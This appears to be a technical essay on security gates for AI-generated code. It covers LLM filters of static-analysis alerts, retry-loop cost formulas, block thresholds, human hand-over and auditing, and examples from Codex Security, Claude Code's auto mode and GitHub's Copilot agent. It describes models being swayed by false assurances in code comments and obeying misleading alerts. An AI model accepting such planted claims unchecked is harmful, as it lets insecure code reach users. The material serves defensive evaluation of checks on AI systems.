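Asking the model to treat assurances as claims to verify worked well on the first set of functions but not reliably on a second. Checking the claims in a separate call, then showing the model which ones the code contradicted, raised DeepSeek Chat's detection rate when given false assurances from 54% to 66%. Qwen-Plus's rate rose half as much, and that increase could have been due to chance.

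These results seem to conflict with the overcompliance that Lunghi and colleagues observed, where models obeyed alerts that contradicted the task. But Liu and Gao asked for a judgement, whereas the models Lunghi and colleagues tested were writing code and had a warning to avoid. The alerts were also false in different ways. A model can refute a claim that a check is missing by pointing to the check. The alert about the server's address described the code accurately and was false only because of the task, so reading the code more carefully wouldn't have helped.

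Liu and Gao wrote their own analyser and showed the models single functions, mostly with reasoning mode switched off. Messages from commercial analysers are worded differently, and an agent that can explore a whole project might check more. Still, a filter should probably verify an analyser's statement that some input is already sanitized before passing it on.

### Starting without the analyser's report

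OpenAI decided not to give its security agent an analyser's alerts as a starting point. *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) gives three reasons (SAST, or static application security testing, is static analysis aimed at security). A list of alerts can draw the agent towards places where the analyser has already looked. The alerts can carry hidden assumptions, for example about which checks make data safe. And if the agent starts from another tool's findings, it is hard to measure what it found by itself.

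Its main example is a web application that checks a redirect address before decoding it. In Python, the code might look like this:

```python
url = request.json["redirect_url"]
if not re.match(r"^/[^/]", url):    # allow only pages on this site
    abort(400)
return redirect(unquote(url))       # decodes %2F to /
```

The check requires one slash followed by something other than a slash, so an attacker's `/%2Fevil.com` passes. Decoding turns it into `//evil.com`, which a browser treats as the address of another website. An analyser can trace the data from the request to the redirect and detect the check along the way, but it usually can't determine whether the check still holds after decoding. If its rules count the check as a sanitizer, it reports nothing. Otherwise, it also flags safe programs that decode first and check afterwards.

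A second check that examines only the analyser's alerts, such as Code Shield's second layer, cannot find a flaw the analyser missed. Codex Security instead reads the repository, works out what each defence is supposed to guarantee and tries to break that guarantee, where possible by running an attack in an isolated environment.

The post gives no measurements, and OpenAI is describing its own product. Liu and Gao's results offer some support for the second reason, since models accepted false assurances. In their tests, true notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, so leaving them out may reduce it only slightly. OpenAI still recommends static analysers for enforcing coding standards, catching straightforward flows of untrusted data and finding known patterns across large amounts of code. It also documents a separate mode of Codex Security that starts from existing alerts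 and ranks those that need action.

### What may differ for generated code

Almost all of this evidence comes from code that people wrote. In generated code, a higher share of alerts may be real, so a careless filter would discard more real flaws. Only one alert in five was correct in the kernel data, compared with about half of Semgrep's alerts on generated code in Firouzi and Ghafari's test. Lunghi and colleagues found a similar share on one of their benchmarks. If BugLens with GPT-5.5 kept the same error rates on 100 alerts, half of them real, it would remove about 40 false alarms and lose 17 or 18 real alerts. It would then remove about two false alarms for each real alert lost, compared with nine on the kernel drivers.

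The effect on a retry loop can be worked out in the same way. If a filter removes a share *r* of false alarms and a share *d* of correct alerts, a gate with error rates *a* and *m* becomes one with

*a*′ = *a*(1 − *r*) and *m*′ = *m* + (1 − *m*)*d*

Here are the results for Semgrep on GPT-4o's programs, 39% of which were unsafe, if the filters performed as they did on kernel drivers with GPT-5.5:

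| Gate | *a* | *m* | Expected drafts | Unsafe share of accepted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep alone | 0.32 | 0.46 | 1.7 | 30% |
| With BugLens's error rates | 0.07 | 0.65 | 1.2 | 31% |
| With EVIDENT's error rates | 0.12 | 0.46 | 1.4 | 25% |

With BugLens's rates, the filter saves half a draft per program, but the accepted code is slightly less safe than without it. With EVIDENT's rates, the accepted code becomes safer, because more safe drafts pass and no additional unsafe ones do. These are illustrations, not predictions, because EVIDENT works only on C and nobody has tested either filter on GPT-4o's Python.

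Generated programs are often short and self-contained, which should make them easier to check. Much of what EVIDENT failed to clear depended on functions or callers elsewhere in the kernel. But models often add comments such as "input is validated above", and a checker might accept them without verifying them. If the same model writes and checks the code, it may also repeat its original mistake. None of these studies measured either effect.

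An alternative to checking an alert a second time is to generate a new draft of the code. EVIDENT takes ten minutes and costs 50 cents, compared with the 10 cents assumed earlier for a new draft. It therefore makes sense to rewrite first and investigate only the alerts that recur. Many of those may be task-bound, and checking them requires the task description as well as the code.

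## Comparing the cases: how to set a threshold

How readily a gate should block code depends on what its errors cost. The cases described so far differ most in the cost of a false alarm:

| Case | Who or what receives the alert | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Task-bound false alarms | Evidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverity | Developer | Reading time, lost trust | A bug that may surface later | A person can dismiss them | Customers' verdicts on alerts |
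| Google's code review | Developer | Reading time, lost trust | Often small | A person can dismiss them | Clicks on "Not useful" |
| Facebook's Zoncolan | Developer or security specialist | Specialist's time | A severe security bug | A person can dismiss them | Reports acted on, severe bugs found |
| Meta's Code Shield | Software that filters model output | A blocked answer | Insecure code reaches the user | Unknown | 50 labelled completions per language |
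| Claude Code's auto mode | Model | One retry, or an interruption after several blocks | Deleted data, leaked credentials | Possible | 10,000 harmless actions, 52 harmful ones |
| Steering, tested by Lunghi and colleagues | Model | Often a broken program | An exploitable program | The commonest alert on BaxBench | Exploits, security tests, a model as judge |
| Semgrep gate, tested by Chen and colleagues | Model | A rejected revision | A flaw that later versions inherit | Unknown | A model as reviewer |
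| EVIDENT, built by Li and colleagues | Second checker, then a person | Cost of the check, reading time if it fails | A memory bug in the kernel | Not relevant to existing code | 200 alerts with known answers |

When a false alarm comes up during a task, a developer can dismiss it in minutes, but in an unattended loop the same alert can make the whole task fail. The evidence also differs between the cases, because Coverity, Google and Facebook mostly recorded how people reacted to alerts. To choose a gate for generated code, a team needs the false-alarm rate *a*, the miss rate *m* and estimates of three costs.

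### The loss per task

Let *c* be the cost of writing and checking one draft, *M* the cost of accepting an unsafe program, and *G* the cost of abandoning a task, which usually means that a developer has to do it. The expected loss per task is

*c* × (expected drafts) + *M* × (probability of accepting unsafe code) + *G* × (probability of abandoning the task)

The cost of a draft includes checking it, which may take longer than writing it. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper on what agents cost to run, counts both for every attempt. It also shows why adding independent checks is expensive, since the share of correct drafts that pass every check falls exponentially with the number of checks. If each check blocks 5% of correct drafts, about 60% pass 10 checks and 21% pass 30.

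Suppose that 30% of drafts are unsafe and a team can choose between two settings. By the retry-loop formulas, independent drafts with no retry limit give these results:

| Setting | *a* | *m* | Expected drafts | Unsafe share of accepted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.82 | 10.9% |
| Lenient | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.23 | 18.4% |

The loop never abandons a task here, so *G* does not affect the comparison. The strict setting needs 0.59 more drafts per task and lowers the chance of accepting unsafe code by 7.5 percentage points. It is the better choice when a miss costs more than about eight drafts (0.59 / 0.075), or 79 cents at 10 cents a draft. Few security flaws cost so little, so on these assumptions the strict setting is nearly always better.

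Now suppose that on 5% of tasks the strict setting blocks every draft, and that the loop gives up on those tasks after five. The strict setting then needs 1.98 drafts per task on average, accepts unsafe code on 10.4% of tasks and abandons 5%. It beats the lenient setting only if

*M* > 9.3*c* + 0.62*G*

If an abandoned task costs an hour of a developer's time, or $100, the break-even point rises from 79 cents to $63. Doubling the price of a draft would then add another 93 cents, while doubling the cost of an abandoned task would add $62. The argument for strict gates rests on the price of a retry, which in this case has little effect on the break-even point.

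If a miss costs more than about $915, the strict loop costs more per task than paying a developer $100 to do all the work. This assumes the developer writes safe code; otherwise, *G* should include the cost of the developer's own flaws, which raises the $915 limit. The strict setting is best between $63 and $915, so a team can choose correctly with only a rough idea of what a miss costs.

The 5% may be optimistic. When Chen and colleagues tested the gate without anchors, more than a quarter of tasks went unfinished. That gate rejected 42% of versions. If retries had passed as often as other versions, more than half would have succeeded, but the model repaired only 21% of the rejected changes.

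The error rates can also be rough, as long as they rank the settings correctly. Iyengar's planning method predicted the success of various set-ups on programming contests. Its worst prediction was typically off by three to nine percentage points, but the set-up it chose was only 0.2 to 1.2 points below the best one, because most of the error affected every set-up alike. Averaging the error rates over tasks did more damage. On real software faults, the planner lost 2.4 points with one pair of error rates for all tasks, almost as much as a fixed threshold (2.6), but only 0.3 with rates that varied by task. A team should therefore record which tasks its false alarms fall on as well as how many there are.

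### Deciding rule by rule

Some checkers give each draft a score, and a team can move the threshold up or down. Semgrep and CodeQL report only which rules matched, so the team has to choose which rules to run. GitHub describes its default set of CodeQL queries as highly precise, and its extended set adds queries of slightly lower precision and severity. Switching between the sets changes more than a hundred queries at once, only some of which suit a given project, so it is better to decide on each rule separately.

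Suppose a rule flags a draft that all the other rules would pass, and that a share *p* of such alerts are correct. Accepting the draft costs *pM* on average. Blocking it starts the loop again, which with the strict setting costs 1.82*c* + 0.109*M*. Blocking is cheaper if

*p* > 0.109 + 1.82*c*/*M*

If a draft costs 10 cents and a missed vulnerability costs $100, the threshold is 11.1%, so a rule that is wrong in 88% of cases would still be worth blocking on. By comparison, Google's limit for code review is 10% wrong.

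The threshold is low because the alternative to a flagged draft is another draft, which may be unsafe too. An alert is useful only if the flagged draft is more likely to be unsafe than its replacement. On BaxBench, DeepSeek's flagged servers were no more likely to be exploitable than its others, so replacing them would have achieved nothing. With the same analyser and tasks, Lunghi and colleagues report that 68% of Qwen2.5-72B's flagged servers were exploitable, against 61% of all its working servers, so blocking the flagged ones would have helped a little.

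A task-bound alert has no replacement draft, so blocking means losing the task. Blocking makes sense only if *pM* is greater than *G*. If a lost task costs $100 and a miss costs $500, more than 20% of the alerts have to be correct. If a miss costs $150, more than about 67% have to be correct.

A low threshold also needs little labelling. If a reviewer reads 20 of a rule's alerts and finds 10 correct, the 95% interval for its precision runs from 30% to 70%. That is too wide for a research paper but enough to show that the rule's precision exceeds 11%. If none of the 20 are correct, the precision could still be as high as 16%, so the reviewer should read more alerts before rejecting the rule. Lunghi and colleagues found with Steering that few rules come up often, which keeps the work manageable.

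Precision alone doesn't settle what to do with an alert, since a model can respond to a correct one by breaking the program. A team also has to ask whether a small change would clear the alert and whether its tasks need the flagged construct:

| What the team finds | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision is above the threshold and a local change clears the alert | Block, and show the model the alert | Python's standard XML parser |
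| Precision is above the threshold but the fix means restructuring the program | Block if the model can manage the rewrite and tests can confirm it, otherwise hand over | `eval` in a calculator |
| The answer depends on code elsewhere in the project | Send recurring alerts to a second check | The file-deletion alert in Apache Jena |
| Precision is below the threshold, or the fault does little harm | Record a warning for a human reviewer | Ordinary random numbers in test code |
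| Correct programs need the construct | Switch the rule off for those tasks | A server open to all addresses |

A warning should go to a person and stay out of the model's prompt, because models often act on alerts that they should ignore. Exceptions to a rule should also be as narrow as possible. The rule about open servers is wrong for BaxBench's containers but could catch a real mistake on a developer's laptop. Claude Code's auto mode has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions, and Anthropic lists narrow exceptions to them, such as installing a package that the project already declares.

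The harm from a miss can also vary within one system. Auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and undo them through version control. It checks only actions that could do more damage, such as shell commands and requests to outside services.

A second check costs much more than a new draft but much less than a lost task. EVIDENT costs about 50 cents per run, but Li and colleagues ran it three times per alert and took the majority result, so matching their figures might cost $1.50 per alert. Codex, a less careful filter, cost $1.20 per alert. These prices strengthen the case for checking only the alerts that remain after the code has been rewritten a couple of times.

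Asking several models to vote doesn't reliably improve a weak second check, because voting removes random errors but can reinforce the ones the models share. In one of Iyengar's tests, on mathematics, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine calls instead of one made almost no difference there, although it helped on a set of science questions.

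### When to stop and hand over

After a block, the loop can write another draft or give the task to a person. Let *s* be the probability that the next draft is safe and passes, and *u* the probability that it is unsafe and passes. Another draft is worth writing if

(*s* + *u*)*G* > *c* + *uM*

The left side is what is saved by not abandoning the task, and the right side is the cost of the draft plus the risk of a miss. If drafts were independent, *s* and *u* would stay the same, and the loop should either run until a draft passed or never start. A limit on the number of drafts makes sense because each blocked draft is evidence that the task may have no safe solution that can pass the check.

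Take the strict setting again, and assume as before that 5% of tasks have a task-bound false alarm, that no safe draft for them can pass, and that unsafe drafts still get through 6% of the time. The value of *s* starts at 47%, falls to 24% after four blocks and reaches 16% after five. With *c* at 10 cents and *G* at $100, the best limits are:

| Cost of a miss | Drafts to allow |
|---|---|
| $200 | 7 |
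| $400 | 5 |
| $800 | 2 |
| $1,000 | 0 |

In the last row, even the first draft isn't worth the risk, and a person should write the code or review every draft. Stroebl and colleagues also found in their experiments that the best number of attempts was zero if a wrong program did enough harm. The best limit depended heavily on the model. For some models the share of wrong programs rose steeply with each attempt, while for others, including the Code Llama family, it rose so slowly that far more attempts were worthwhile. The researchers could not explain the difference, so a team has to find its limit from its own records.

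With a limit of five, about 54 tasks in every 1,000 would go to a person, 37 of them because of a task-bound false alarm. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 13 or 14 hours, far less than reading every alert. But most would be false alarms, and false alarms made Coverity's customers lose patience. To reduce them, the team should switch a rule off for a kind of task once a developer has found two or three times that the task required the flagged construct.

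The person taking over should receive the task, the rejected drafts and the alerts. The same alert on every draft suggests that the task itself triggers a false alarm or that the model can't apply the fix, while a different alert each time suggests that the task is difficult. Auto mode catches both patterns by limiting consecutive blocks and total blocks per session.

### Auditing accepted code

Nothing in the loop reveals its misses, so someone has to read a random sample of accepted programs. If the team also reads a random sample of first drafts, which gives the base rate *v*, it can work out the miss rate:

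*m* = (unsafe share of accepted code) × (share of drafts that pass) / *v*

In the strict example, this is 0.109 × 0.55 / 0.3, or 0.2.

The sample has to be large enough to distinguish the strict setting from the lenient one. If reviewers read 50 accepted programs and find six unsafe, the 95% interval runs from 6% to 24%, which includes both the strict setting's 10.9% and the lenient one's 18.4%. If they read 200 and find 22 unsafe, the interval runs from 7% to 16%, which excludes the lenient figure. At a quarter of an hour per program, the larger sample costs $5,000. When a miss costs $500, choosing the wrong setting loses about $35 per task, so an audit that prevented that mistake would pay for itself after about 140 tasks.

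Programs that were blocked several times before passing deserve extra attention, even if there are few of them. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, human experts reviewed answers that had passed a check and found that the share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts needed to pass. Language-model judges underestimated how often the check had accepted wrong answers, which is a reason to have people do at least part of the audit.

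If reviewers read a larger share of the late programs than of the early ones, they have to weight each group by its share of all accepted programs. Suppose that 95% of accepted programs pass within three drafts. Reviewers read 100 of these and find 10 unsafe, then read 50 of the later ones and find 15 unsafe. The overall estimate is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 30% = 11%. Dividing the 25 unsafe programs by the 150 read would give 17%, an error large enough to make the strict gate look like the lenient one.

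Changing the model that generates the code can change all of these figures. Iyengar compared how 19 scoring models rated wrong answers from a small and a large version of Llama 3.1. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 let through more wrong answers from the large version. Resetting the threshold for each version so that 90% of its correct answers passed removed the difference. A team with a scored checker can adjust for a new model by moving the threshold. Semgrep and CodeQL don't offer this adjustment, so a team using them has to run the new model on a sample of the team's tasks, label the results and review the rules again.

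### GitHub's gate for coding agents

GitHub runs a gate of this kind on code from its Copilot cloud agent, which works on a task by itself and submits the result for review as a pull request. According to GitHub's documentation, CodeQL looks for vulnerabilities in the code, a second tool checks newly added packages against a database of known problems, and a third searches for passwords and keys. If any of them finds something, the agent tries to fix it before completing the pull request. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (June 2026) announced the same checks for other companies' agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The checks are free and on by default.

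Nothing in the documentation suggests that an unresolved alert at this gate stops the agent from submitting its work, and a person has to review and merge every pull request anyway. The person who requested the change can't approve it. An alert that the agent can't clear therefore adds perhaps a quarter of an hour of reading instead of wasting the whole task. With *G* at $25, the strict setting in the example would be worth using if a miss cost more than about $16. That favours the extended set of CodeQL queries over the default one, although GitHub doesn't say which set the agent uses.

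The agent also runs the project's own tests, as GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) explains. These tests should catch some of the programs the agent breaks while clearing false alarms.

On the agent's GitHub settings page, a repository's administrator can turn whole tools on or off. If one CodeQL rule conflicts with what a project needs, the only documented remedy is to turn off CodeQL for the agent, which would disable every other CodeQL rule too. The check on new packages has the clearest threshold, since it looks only for malware and for vulnerabilities rated High or Critical. The documentation gives no limit on how often the agent may try to fix an alert.

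GitHub also publishes no error rates. It reports that the checks have prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" since October 2025, but not how many changes they examined, how many of the alerts were correct or what they missed. An alert that the agent has cleared may have been false. The session logs record what the tools analysed and how the agent responded. A team that uses the gate could read a few dozen of those alerts to estimate the precision of the rules that fire most often, and a sample of the merged changes to estimate how much unsafe code still gets through.
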